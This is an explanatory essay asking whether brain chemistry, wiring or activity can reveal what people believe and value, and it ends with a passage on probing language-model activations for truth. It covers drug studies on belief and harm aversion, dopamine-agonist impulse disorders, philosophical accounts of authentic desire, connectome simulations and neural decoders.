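Psychedelics seem able to change long-held beliefs. These drugs act mainly on a type of serotonin receptor, and some people who take them report a new view of reality. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after they took psychedelics. On average, respondents moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Most of the changes remained six months later. The respondents had chosen to take the drugs, and many presumably hoped for such an experience. But a controlled trial comparing psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, with a standard antidepressant found changes in the same direction.

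In a trial published in 2025, Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin to clergy from several religions. Those who had taken it reported more positive changes in their religious practice and attitudes to their religion than those still on the waiting list. Expectation could explain some of the difference, because everyone knew who had taken the drug and people who volunteer for such a trial may be unusually open to its effects.

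Psilocybin can make the boundary between oneself and the world seem to disappear, and people probably then make sense of that experience with ideas they already have or hear from others. This is a more likely explanation for the shift towards panpsychism than the molecule itself containing the doctrine. Still, if the drug causes the belief changes, serotonin affects more than how quickly people learn, because it can also push many people towards one kind of belief about the world.

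### How much a chemical level could tell

Most of these results fit the view that dopamine and serotonin affect how people revise beliefs and how firmly they hold them, but don't determine what they believe. That view needs qualifying, because the haloperidol and psilocybin results show that a drug can make some kinds of belief more likely. The L-DOPA result also shows that a drug can affect what people believe, since someone who learns less from bad news will end up with different beliefs about her risks. Still, a chemical can help cause a belief even if we can't tell from its level what the belief is.

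The concentration of a single brain chemical couldn't reveal very much about what a person believes. Suppose Ana either believes or doesn't believe each of twenty propositions, such as "the pharmacy closes at six" and "Omar has a bicycle". There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If a chemist measures the concentration of dopamine in Ana's brain and can distinguish 32 levels, the measurement carries at most 5 bits of information, because 32 is 2⁵. Identifying one combination for certain takes 20 bits. Even if each combination reliably corresponded to one level, each level would correspond to an average of 32,768 combinations.

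The 20-bit figure assumes that every combination of beliefs is equally likely. Some beliefs tend to occur together, so the chemist would need fewer than 20 bits on average for these twenty, but Ana has far more than twenty beliefs.

One objection is that dopamine has no single level, because its release varies from region to region. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Aquili and Lim, 2025) describes a study in which people with greater dopamine release in parts of the striatum and prefrontal cortex were more willing to work for large, uncertain rewards, while people with greater release in the insula were less willing. So it matters where the chemist measures. If she measured four regions that varied independently, she would get 5 bits from each, or 20 in total, enough for all twenty propositions.

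The brain also has many neuromodulators besides dopamine. Measuring 50 chemicals in 200 regions would give the chemist 10,000 measurements and up to 50,000 bits. The actual number of bits would be lower, since levels in different regions often rise and fall together, but it could still be large. One chemical level therefore holds too little information to reveal Ana's beliefs, but a detailed enough chemical map might hold enough.

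The drug experiments are better evidence against the map. If Ana's beliefs were stored in the levels of these chemicals, a drug that changed the levels across much of her brain should change many of her beliefs too. She might come to believe that the pharmacy closes at four and that Omar is a dentist. Nothing like this happened to the volunteers who took L-DOPA, sulpiride or haloperidol, and Barnby's volunteers agreed with the same sorts of statements as before. Beliefs could still depend on the relative pattern of the levels, if the drugs leave enough of it intact. But the levels also change when people sleep, eat or get a fright, and Ana's belief about the pharmacy survives all of that.

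Synapses are chemical too, but they belong to neurochemistry in the broad sense, and the argument is only about the narrow sense. Twenty synapses that can each be strong or weak have 2²⁰ possible arrangements, and the brain has vastly more than twenty synapses, so a lack of capacity would not prevent them from storing beliefs.

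## How brain chemicals change what people value

Preferences vary in strength, so a chemical could make them stronger or weaker. For example, Ana would presumably accept an electric shock for some amount of money, and a chemical could raise or lower that amount. It is hard to see how the level of one chemical could determine whether she believes the pharmacy closes at six, because that is a yes-or-no question. Drugs might therefore change what people value while leaving most of their beliefs alone.

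"Value" can mean a reward estimate, a preference or a moral conviction, and these can conflict in one person. Suppose Ana has learned to expect a loss of 10p for every pound she puts into a slot machine. If she plays with her lunch money anyway, she prefers playing to eating at that moment, though she may still think gambling is wrong. The research on prediction errors concerned reward estimates, whereas most experiments on drugs and moral behaviour measure preferences.

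### The price of a shock

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports two double-blind studies of how much money healthy volunteers wanted for causing pain. In one, 89 people took either a single dose of citalopram, the serotonin antidepressant, or a placebo. In the other, 86 people took either levodopa (L-DOPA) or a placebo.

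The experimenters first adjusted an electric shock to each volunteer's wrist until it was mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but in half the choices the shocks were for a stranger in another room. Nobody else would know what the volunteer had chosen. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out, so any choice could have real consequences. The analysis left out ten people who either didn't believe there was a stranger or didn't mind the shocks.

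Crockett and colleagues described each person's choices with a number κ (kappa), called harm aversion, which lies between 0 and 1. If an option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its extra value to the person is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 would give up large sums to avoid a single shock. In the full model, a loss can count for more than a gain of the same size. The formula above sets this loss aversion to 1, so losses and gains count equally. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

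A person is indifferent between the options when ΔV is 0, which happens when Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ). This ratio is the price of one shock. The paper's main text doesn't state whether Δm is in pounds or pence, but only pounds fit its other results. In pounds, a price of 35p gives a κ of 0.35/1.35, or 0.26, and a price of 60p gives 0.375, a rise of about 0.12. In pence, κ would rise only from 0.972 to 0.984. The paper reports that citalopram raised κ by 0.08 for shocks to oneself and 0.11 for shocks to others, after allowing for mood.

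The average prices in the citalopram study, and the values of κ that they roughly correspond to, were:

| Who gets the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 35p (κ ≈ 0.26) | 60p (κ ≈ 0.38) |
| A stranger | 44p (κ ≈ 0.31) | 73p (κ ≈ 0.42) |

Suppose Ana can earn an extra 50p by taking one more shock. With a κ of 0.26, the offer is worth 0.74 × 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.11 to her, and she accepts. With a κ of 0.375, it is worth 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.375, or about −0.06, and she refuses.

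Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram gave themselves about 30 fewer shocks than people on placebo, and gave the stranger about 35 fewer. The drug didn't change how much pain they could stand. Being slower to act can't explain the effect either, because pressing a key added shocks in half the choices and removed them in the other half. Lighter people, who got more of the drug per kilogram, showed a larger effect, although body weight may also be linked to other differences in brain chemistry.

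On placebo, people wanted about 10p more to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, which Crockett and colleagues call hyperaltruism. Citalopram left the gap in κ unchanged, at about 0.05. Levodopa reduced it, so that people no longer wanted significantly more money to shock the stranger than themselves, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The evidence for levodopa's effect is weaker, because the result was only just significant (p = 0.040) and a direct test of whether the two drugs differ in their effect on hyperaltruism was not significant (p = 0.152).

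Each of these drug effects comes from one study with fewer than 50 people per group. Without drugs, the results of the underlying task have replicated reasonably well. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes a repeat in which people chose the less painful option in 42% of choices about someone else and 37% of choices about themselves. κ was also higher for choices about someone else (0.41 against 0.36), but not significantly.

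### Caring more about pain, or less about money

Citalopram raised both prices by about 70%. We would expect this if pain came to matter 70% more to people, but also if money came to matter about 40% less. Either change would have the same effect on κ, which measures only the weight of shocks relative to money. Crockett and colleagues suggest that serotonin affects how people weigh unpleasant outcomes against pleasant ones in general, rather than specifically their concern for others.

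The levodopa result is harder to interpret because it may not reflect a change in values. People don't know how much a shock hurts a stranger, so they may ask for more money as a precaution. Crockett and colleagues suggest that dopamine might reduce this uncertainty. If it does, levodopa changed what people believed about the stranger's pain without changing their concern for the stranger. The researchers also mention evidence that raising dopamine can make people dislike inequality more. Someone who wanted to treat themselves and the stranger equally would stop charging extra for the stranger's pain, and it would be odd to call that person more selfish.

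Other research does suggest that levodopa can make people more selfish. Aquili and Lim describe an experiment in which people on levodopa offered others less money when the recipients couldn't punish a stingy offer, but the drug made no significant difference when they could. So even if levodopa changed how much people cared about others' earnings, a chemist would also need to know whether recipients could punish them to predict their offers.

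### Judgments of right and wrong

*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reviews an earlier experiment that comes closer to testing moral convictions than the shock experiment, which didn't ask anyone to say what was right. Volunteers judged dilemmas such as whether it is permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Citalopram made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. The effect appeared only when the harm was emotionally vivid, and almost entirely in people who scored high on empathy.

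A verdict on one imaginary case is not a principle that someone lives by, and it may reflect a general reluctance to say yes. Siegel and Crockett cite a study in which negative emotions made people more likely to answer "not permissible" both when asked about harming one person to save many and when asked about *not* harming that person. If citalopram works in a similar way, whether it seems to make people stricter or more relaxed about killing could depend on how the question is worded.

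Siegel and Crockett also describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers, and lowering their serotonin made them more likely to. Both treatments changed a preference, how much money people would give up to punish an unfair proposer, but not their moral judgment of how fair the offers were.

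### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

A much larger change in what people want sometimes follows treatment for Parkinson's disease. The disease kills cells that produce dopamine. Doctors treat it with levodopa or with dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, people with Parkinson's have a reputation for being punctual, cautious and uninterested in novelty. Yet some who take agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. A French patient called Jean-Michel told AFP (*Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires*) that he began playing online games on his phone and was eventually making as many as 500 payments a month, of 50 to 100 euros each. He was diagnosed in 2017, and the addiction began in 2023.

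The best-known study of how common this is, called DOMINION, was published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010. They interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that the researchers selected patients at random from those attending clinics, and that a drug manufacturer supported the study. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients* gives the main figures. At the time of the interview, 13.6% of patients had at least one of four disorders:

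- compulsive buying, 5.7%
- problem gambling, 5.0%
- binge eating, 4.3%
- compulsive sexual behaviour, 3.5%

Among patients on agonists, 17% had one of these disorders, compared with 7% of patients not on them, according to MDedge's report on the researchers' conference presentation.

Later studies have found higher rates, partly because they count cases differently. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) summarises a study that followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those who began without a disorder, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The figure was 52% for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had. These figures include people who developed a disorder and then recovered, whom a single interview could miss. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic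 treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 349 studies, most of them of Parkinson's patients. Most estimates of how many patients have such behaviours fell between 15% and 35%. For gambling alone, the median estimate was 3.9%.

A difference in disorder rates between people who take agonists and people who don't could have another cause. Younger patients are at higher risk, so if doctors give them agonists more often, age explains part of the difference. But the disorders in Corvol's study gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists, which age can't explain. They also occur in people without Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* covers patients who take agonists for pituitary tumours, and finds that the drugs roughly double the odds of a disorder (odds ratio 2.39). For gambling alone, the increase was not statistically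 significant. Together, these findings are good evidence that agonists cause many of these disorders.

These studies recorded what people did and felt driven to do, not their reward estimates or moral convictions. One hypothesis is that agonists keep stimulating dopamine receptors even when the brain's own dopamine dips after a loss, so a gambler doesn't learn how poorly the machine pays. If so, the drug changes his preference by distorting his estimate of the reward. Alternatively, he might know that he will lose and feel compelled to play anyway. Counting how many patients gamble can't distinguish between these explanations.

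It would also be hard to identify the gamblers by measuring the drug in their blood. Staubo, Fuskevåg and colleagues (2025), in *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, took three blood samples in one day from each of 100 Parkinson's patients on agonists. Total exposure to ropinirole correlated only weakly with scores on a questionnaire about impulse control (r = 0.27), and exposure to pramipexole had practically no correlation (r = 0.03). The true relationship could be stronger, because blood levels imperfectly reflect what happens in the brain and many patients under-reported their problems. Still, among patients who take the same agonist, one may start to gamble, another may shop compulsively, and many develop no disorder. Wolfschlag and colleagues report that compulsive sexuality and gambling are more common in men, and compulsive shopping and eating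 in women. The drug seems to strengthen some kinds of urge without determining which one a given person will have.

### Does this show that values are chemical?

Even if changing a chemical changes what people value, it doesn't follow that what they value is chemical. Similarly, a tax can nearly double the price of coffee and make people drink less of it, but this doesn't show that their taste for coffee is a tax. To explain why people want coffee in the first place, we would have to talk about flavour, habit and being tired in the morning.

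Suppose Ana and Omar would each accept a shock for 35p. Ana wants the money to buy her sister a present, and Omar wants it because he likes winning. Ana minds shocks because they hurt, and Omar minds them mostly because they remind him of an accident. If citalopram raises both their prices to 60p, κ describes the change exactly and is the same for both. Neither κ nor the rise in serotonin explains why either of them cares about money or pain. Ana's conviction that it would be wrong to shock a stranger for fun may not correspond to any price.

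The drug experiments show that how much someone values one thing against another depends partly on neurochemistry in the narrow sense, and that a single pill can change it within a few hours. Values may well be chemical in the broad sense too, which includes synapses. Serotonin levels may be too crude to capture why Omar dreads shocks, but his accident presumably left some trace in his synapses. The experiments don't support this broader claim, because they changed the levels of signalling chemicals but not people's histories.

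### Which desires are the patient's own?

Emma took ropinirole for restless legs syndrome. She began to gamble and shop compulsively, lost at least £30,000, and told the BBC it was as if something were "controlling" her, according to hirado.hu's *Tönkretette az életem* (2026). It seems natural to say that the urge to gamble wasn't really hers, but it isn't obvious what this means, because the urge was in her head and she acted on it.

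One answer is that the urge came from a drug, whereas her real desires come from her. Kahane and Savulescu (2013) give a reason to doubt this in *Normal Human Variation*. Replying to critics who say that citalopram impairs moral judgment by raising serotonin, they point out that everyone's brain already contains serotonin, at levels that differ from person to person and that nobody chose. There is no pristine state for drugs to distort. If a chemical cause were enough to make a desire inauthentic, nobody would have any authentic desires.

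In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test of whether a desire is a person's own that doesn't depend on where the desire comes from. People have first-order desires, such as wanting to gamble, and second-order desires, which are about their other desires, such as wanting not to be moved by the urge to gamble. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it, meaning that she wants it to lead her to act. Frankfurt contrasts two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. When the unwilling addict gives in, he is in a sense a bystander to his own craving, while the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own.

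If Emma wished she could stop, she resembles the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt's account explains why the urge seemed foreign to her. Valérie Mesnage, a neurologist in Paris, told AFP that agonists can restore patients' lost *élan vital*, or zest for life, but that this effect can get out of control. A patient might take an agonist, regain her old interest in gardening and be delighted. Her desire to garden would depend on the drug just as Emma's urge did. The appeal to drugs would wrongly treat that desire as foreign, while Frankfurt's account can treat it as hers because she endorses it.

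But a drug might also change what people endorse. Suppose Omar takes ropinirole and starts to gamble. He doesn't feel controlled. He decides he used to be timid and likes the bolder man he has become. Six months later he stops taking the drug, looks at his bank account and is appalled. On Frankfurt's account, the desire to gamble was his own while he was taking the drug, because he endorsed it then. Many people would say instead that the drug had distorted his judgment too.

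Omar is imaginary, but some real patients also seem not to regard their behaviour as a problem. In a Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues cite, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55% of patients, but only 17% of patients reported it themselves. Some were probably ashamed to report it, but France's medicines agency warns that these changes can develop gradually without the patient being aware of them, according to VIDAL's *Sécuriser l'usage des médicaments dopaminergiques*.

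In 1975 Gary Watson raised the more basic objection that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it has no special authority to decide which of the others are really the person's own. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need backing too, and so on without end. Watson thinks we should look instead at what the person judges to be good or worth doing. This is something like the third sense of value, a conviction as opposed to a preference, and it explains why Emma's urge might not count as hers even if it was her strongest desire. It doesn't help with Omar, though, because his judgment about what is worth doing changed along with his desires. Frankfurt later said that the regress stops when a person is satisfied with a desire and has no wish to change it, but a drug could presumably produce that satisfaction too.

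Other philosophers add a condition about history. In John Christman's version, a desire is a person's own only if she wouldn't reject it once she understood how she came to have it. If Omar would disown his gambling on learning what ropinirole can do, then his desire to gamble isn't his own, which is plausible. The gardener's interest in gardening can still count as her own, since she knows that the drug revived it and doesn't mind. But people's answers may depend on the state they are in when they reflect. If Omar is still taking the drug, it may influence his answer. If he stops taking it first, his Parkinson's is untreated, and the disease changes his dopamine too.

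## Reading beliefs from brain wiring and brain activity

Ana's belief that the pharmacy closes at six survives sleep, meals and changes in her dopamine, so whatever stores it must be more durable than the level of a signalling chemical. It must also be more durable than her firing patterns, because long-term memories survive even when surgeons cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, as they sometimes do. A chemist looking for a dispositional belief, one that Ana holds without thinking of it, should therefore look for a lasting structure. The most popular candidate is the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of the synapses.

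In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than of molecular or subcellular details. Such changes are still part of neurochemistry in the broad sense. The neuroscientists did not agree on which features someone would have to measure. Candidates include the receptors at each synapse, how readily each neuron fires, and the insulation around nerve fibres. A majority ruled out only details at the scale of atoms or smaller. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where biologists know that groups of three DNA letters specify the building blocks of proteins, whereas nobody knows what, if anything, does the same job in memory.

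Survey respondents also estimated the probability that an animal's brain holds enough information to decode at least some long-term memories after scientists have preserved it chemically, with its structure intact but all activity stopped. The median estimate was 41%, but few respondents may hold a view near the median, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Asked what else a reader would need besides a static snapshot of the brain, 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Lewis's interpreter has some information of this kind, having started with Karl's whole history, but Ana's chemist has none.

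Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists who received the survey responded, so these figures may not represent the field. A memory is also not quite a belief. Ana may remember reading "closes at 6" but no longer believe it, because Omar has told her the notice is out of date.

### A false memory in mice

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used engrams to give mice a memory of something that had never happened. They had altered the mice so that, during a period the researchers chose, active neurons in part of the hippocampus would start making a light-sensitive protein. Light from an optical fibre could then make those same neurons fire again. The experiment had three steps:

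1. A mouse explored box A, where nothing bad happened, and the neurons active at the time made the protein.
2. The researchers moved the mouse to box B, switched on the light to reactivate the neurons from box A, and gave the mouse shocks to its feet.
3. They put the mouse back in box A. It froze in fear more than control mice did, although it had never had a shock there.

The mice didn't show the same fear in an unfamiliar third box, so they had not become more fearful in general. The method worked with neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, but not in the neighbouring CA1.

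This is strong evidence that the labelled cells were involved in the memory of box A, but the researchers did not decode that memory. They knew which box the cells were connected with because they had put the mouse in it. The experiment gave them no way to examine an unfamiliar mouse and work out which boxes it remembered or what those boxes looked like. Similarly, someone who can't read Japanese could bookmark a page of a Japanese cookbook while a friend cooks from it, and find the recipe again next week. To find Ana's cells this way, the chemist would have had to be there when Ana read the notice.

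It is also unclear whether the mice believed that box A was dangerous. Their freezing fits that belief, but also fits an automatic fear of the kind Gendler calls an alief.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even if most neuroscientists are right about connectivity, a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, may not be enough for the chemist. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but it has been hard to interpret. When something touches the worm's tail, the worm speeds forward. The touch-sensitive neurons responsible make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neurons, but only one of those classes is essential to the response, and just two chemical synapses and two electrical junctions link it to the touch-sensitive neurons. Biologists identified the essential class by killing cells and watching what the worm did.

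Reading beliefs from wiring is difficult partly because neuromodulators can change which connections matter. A crab has a cluster of about 27 neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of its stomach. Depending on the neuromodulators present, a connection in this cluster can be strong or silent, and a neuron can switch from one rhythm to another. Cornelia Bargmann concludes in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that every wiring map contains several circuits, some active and some latent. So the chemist may need to measure dopamine and serotonin levels to know what the connections will do, even if those levels don't store beliefs.

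Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its activity. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other. But when the researchers simulated the responses from the wiring, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average measured response for every pair (*R*² below 0).

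One reason for the mismatch is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the match was somewhat better but still poor. In 2023 another group published *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, a draft map of one kind of this signalling, based on data about which neurons make which signalling molecules and receptors.

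Newer work by the laboratory that produced the 2023 atlas suggests that the wiring is more useful. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the researchers trained a model on part of the activity data and had it predict the rest. They allowed signals in the model to travel only along the worm's real connections. The model predicted responses well, even between neurons with no direct connection, but did poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring diagram or removed the constraint. The wiring therefore contains a good deal of information about activity, but the researchers needed activity recordings to extract it.

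Results from flies support the same conclusion. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons using the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord. They took settings, such as the effect of a single synapse, from an earlier model and didn't tune them. In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number and type that each neuron had, it reached 18%.

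The wiring matters here, but it contributed less than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote the rule that turns the fly towards or away from the stronger smell. The network supplied a single number for this rule, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. In a smaller arena, flies with shuffled wiring reached on average 0.1 of three sources. When the researchers manually fixed the number near its normal value, the same flies reached 2.55.

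The simulation was also bad at telling smells apart. In a real fly, a given smell activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which are important for learning about smells. In the simulation, every smell activated about 68% of them, and the most active cells were nearly the same each time. This interfered with learning. Real flies learn to avoid a smell when dopamine weakens certain synapses while the smell is present. When Minnick and colleagues imitated this process, the simulated flies began to turn away from the smell, but they also did so if the punishment signal had come without any smell. Their learning became specific to the smell only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. That correction came from measurements of living flies, because the wiring diagram did not show that it was needed.

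Minnick and colleagues trace other failures to electrical junctions between neurons, which their wiring data don't include, and to the simulation's lack of ongoing background activity. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, therefore describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring rather than of the living brain.

A simulation can also succeed for the wrong reason. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on a worm's connectome that controlled the body of a digital fly through a decoder. The researchers had trained the decoder to imitate the movements of real flies, and the body walked like a fly. This doesn't show that worms know how to walk on six legs, because the decoder had learned to supply what the worm's wiring lacked. A flexible enough decoder of brain activity could likewise supply information that the activity lacks.

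### A mouse's expectations

Recordings of activity avoid some of these problems because they show what a circuit is doing under whatever neuromodulators are present. They are also a more natural place to look for occurrent beliefs, those active at a given moment. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough attempts to find something like a credence in a brain. It uses recordings that the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, made from 139 mice.

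Each mouse watched for a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. If the mouse got it right, it received water. The trials came in blocks of 20 to 100. The pattern appeared on the right with a probability of 0.2 in some blocks and 0.8 in others, and no signal marked the change between blocks. The pattern was sometimes faint or invisible, so knowing which side was more likely helped the mouse.

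Suppose a mouse glimpses something that is twice as likely if the pattern is on the right as it is if the pattern is on the left. If *p* is the prior probability of "right", meaning its probability before the glimpse, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | glimpse) = 2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*)

In the 0.2 block this is 0.4/1.2, or 1/3, and in the 0.8 block it is 1.6/1.8, or 8/9. So after the same glimpse, the mouse should choose left in one block and right in the other.

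The mice used the blocks, though not perfectly. When the pattern was invisible, they chose correctly 58.7% of the time. An observer who estimated the prior from past trials as well as possible, and chose each side as often as that estimate suggested, would have scored 61.1%.

Findling and colleagues then trained decoders to predict the prior from the firing of neurons in the half-second or so before each pattern appeared. Firing rates and the prior both change slowly, so they can seem related by coincidence. The researchers therefore also tried to decode priors from 1,000 made-up sessions, and counted a result only if they decoded the real prior better than 95% of the made-up ones. They could decode the prior from 73 of 242 brain regions, or 30.2%, whereas chance would produce about 12. With a stricter test that also used brain imaging, the figure was 24.0%. The regions ranged from early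 visual areas to areas that control movement. When the decoded prior favoured "right", the mice were more likely to choose right on the invisible trials.

A mouse that expects the pattern on the right might lean that way, and the decoder might be picking up its posture. The researchers could partly predict the prior from videos of the mice in 38% of the sessions they checked. The neurons still carried information about the prior after the researchers subtracted what the videos could predict.

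This looks a lot like reading a credence. The decoded number represents how likely something is, changes with experience and helps to predict what the mouse does. However, the decoders learned to predict the estimate that an ideal observer would make from the patterns shown so far. The mice seem to have used a simpler method, averaging their own recent choices and giving more weight to the latest ones. If a mouse wrongly chooses right when the pattern is on the left, the ideal observer's estimate shifts towards left, but the mouse's average shifts towards right.

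This simpler rule fitted the mice's choices and neural activity better. But the researchers couldn't test which regions encode the simpler estimate, because that would have required an exact model of how the mice behave. The 24% and 30% figures therefore describe where scientists can find traces of what a mouse ought to expect, which only approximates what it does expect.

The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had designed the task so that one probability mattered. They fitted a new decoder to each session. Ana's chemist has no list of questions to guide the search, and Ana's brain holds beliefs about every subject she knows about.

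### Belief and disbelief in the scanner

People, unlike mice, can say what they believe. In 2008, Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen scanned 14 adults as they read statements on subjects from arithmetic to religion and marked each one true, false or undecidable. On average, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, was more active when people judged a statement true than when they judged it false. A follow-up study in 2009 found the same difference in 15 Christians and 15 nonbelievers, for both religious and non-religious statements.

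If this signal were reliable, it would show that Ana agreed with a statement but not what the statement was. It would be much the same whether she was agreeing that the pharmacy closes at six or that two and two make four. It also may not be specific to belief, because the same region responds to rewards and may be active because agreeing is more pleasant than disagreeing. An average difference across 14 people also doesn't show that anyone could tell from one scan whether Ana accepted a particular statement.

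### Decoding language and images

Other decoders try to recover the content. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues had three people each listen to 16 hours of stories in a scanner. For each person, they built a model that predicts how that person's brain will respond to a series of words. To decode a new scan, the program uses a language model to propose many phrases, predicts the response to each with the person's own model, and keeps the phrases whose predicted responses best match the scan. The decoded text often captured the gist. When a speaker in one story mentioned not having a driving licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started learning to drive.

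The method also worked to some extent when people silently told themselves a story or watched a film without sound. It failed when they deliberately did something else, such as naming animals in their heads, and when the researchers used a model built for a different person. In 2025, Tang and Huth adapted a decoder to someone new with about an hour of scans.

Tomoyasu Horikawa reported in 2025 that he could generate written descriptions of short video clips from the brain activity of six people watching them and, less accurately, from their brain activity when they remembered the clips. In the same year, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech from electrodes in the brains of four people with severe paralysis. When participants imagined saying sentences, the best accuracy was 74% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The decoder could also detect some numbers when people silently counted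 shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to count in words.

These are remarkable results, and they rule out the idea that the content of a thought is always hidden from anyone but the thinker. But each decoder had to learn what brain activity means from something the researchers already knew:

- Tang and colleagues knew which words people had heard.
- Horikawa knew what the videos showed.
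- Kunz and colleagues knew which words they had asked people to attempt or imagine.

Researchers who train probes on language models also need labelled examples. None of these methods gives the chemist a general way to work out what a physical state represents without such examples.

### Decoding a thought and finding a belief

A perfect decoder might print "the pharmacy closes at seven" while Ana lies in the scanner. She might believe this, but she might also be listening to someone else say it, remembering a notice she now knows to be wrong, or rehearsing a lie for Omar. The decoder would print the same sentence in every case, so it would identify the proposition but not Ana's attitude towards it.

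Researchers could combine a content decoder with a second decoder based on a better version of Harris's signal. The first would pick up "the pharmacy closes at seven", and the second would show that Ana rejects it. Nothing in principle seems to prevent this, and it might work well for simple statements that people sincerely accept or reject. But to build the second decoder, researchers would have to decide which examples count as belief.

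Juliet is the professor who sincerely defends racial equality but underrates her black students. A decoder trained on people's answers to questions would probably classify her as believing in equality. One trained on how people grade essays and what surprises them might give the opposite result. Each could be accurate by the standard its makers had chosen. More brain data wouldn't settle which standard to use, because the disagreement is about what belief is.

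Most of Ana's beliefs would also be missing from any recording, because she isn't thinking about them. An experimenter could get her to think about one by asking about it. But if he asked whether the pharmacy closes at eleven seconds past four in the morning, Ana would be considering the question for the first time, and the scanner might record her forming a belief rather than reveal one she already had.

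## Looking for beliefs inside language models

An engineer who wants to know whether a language model believes that the pharmacy closes at six can see every activation in the model, but like the chemist, she still has to work out what they mean. Most researchers start from examples whose meaning they already know, as the builders of brain decoders do.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why researchers would look inside a model rather than rely on the usual tests of belief. An economist can test whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering her a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

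### How a probe works

Researchers can train probes, the small classifiers that recovered the Othello board from a model's activations, to detect truth as well. They go through four steps:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary".
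2. They run the model on each statement and save the activations from one layer.
3. They train the probe to predict "true" or "false" from the activations alone, without access to the sentence.
4. They test it on statements that it didn't see in training.

The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total is above some threshold. The activations can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe's weights then define a direction in that space, and the total measures how far the point lies in that direction. When such a probe works well, researchers often say they have found a truth direction.

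Some probes are very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that Lennart Bürger and colleagues built in 2024 for Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model. The classifier used the activations of layer 12 to identify unambiguous truths and falsehoods with 94% accuracy. The middle layers were the most informative, so the model seems to compute whether a statement is true well before it produces any output.

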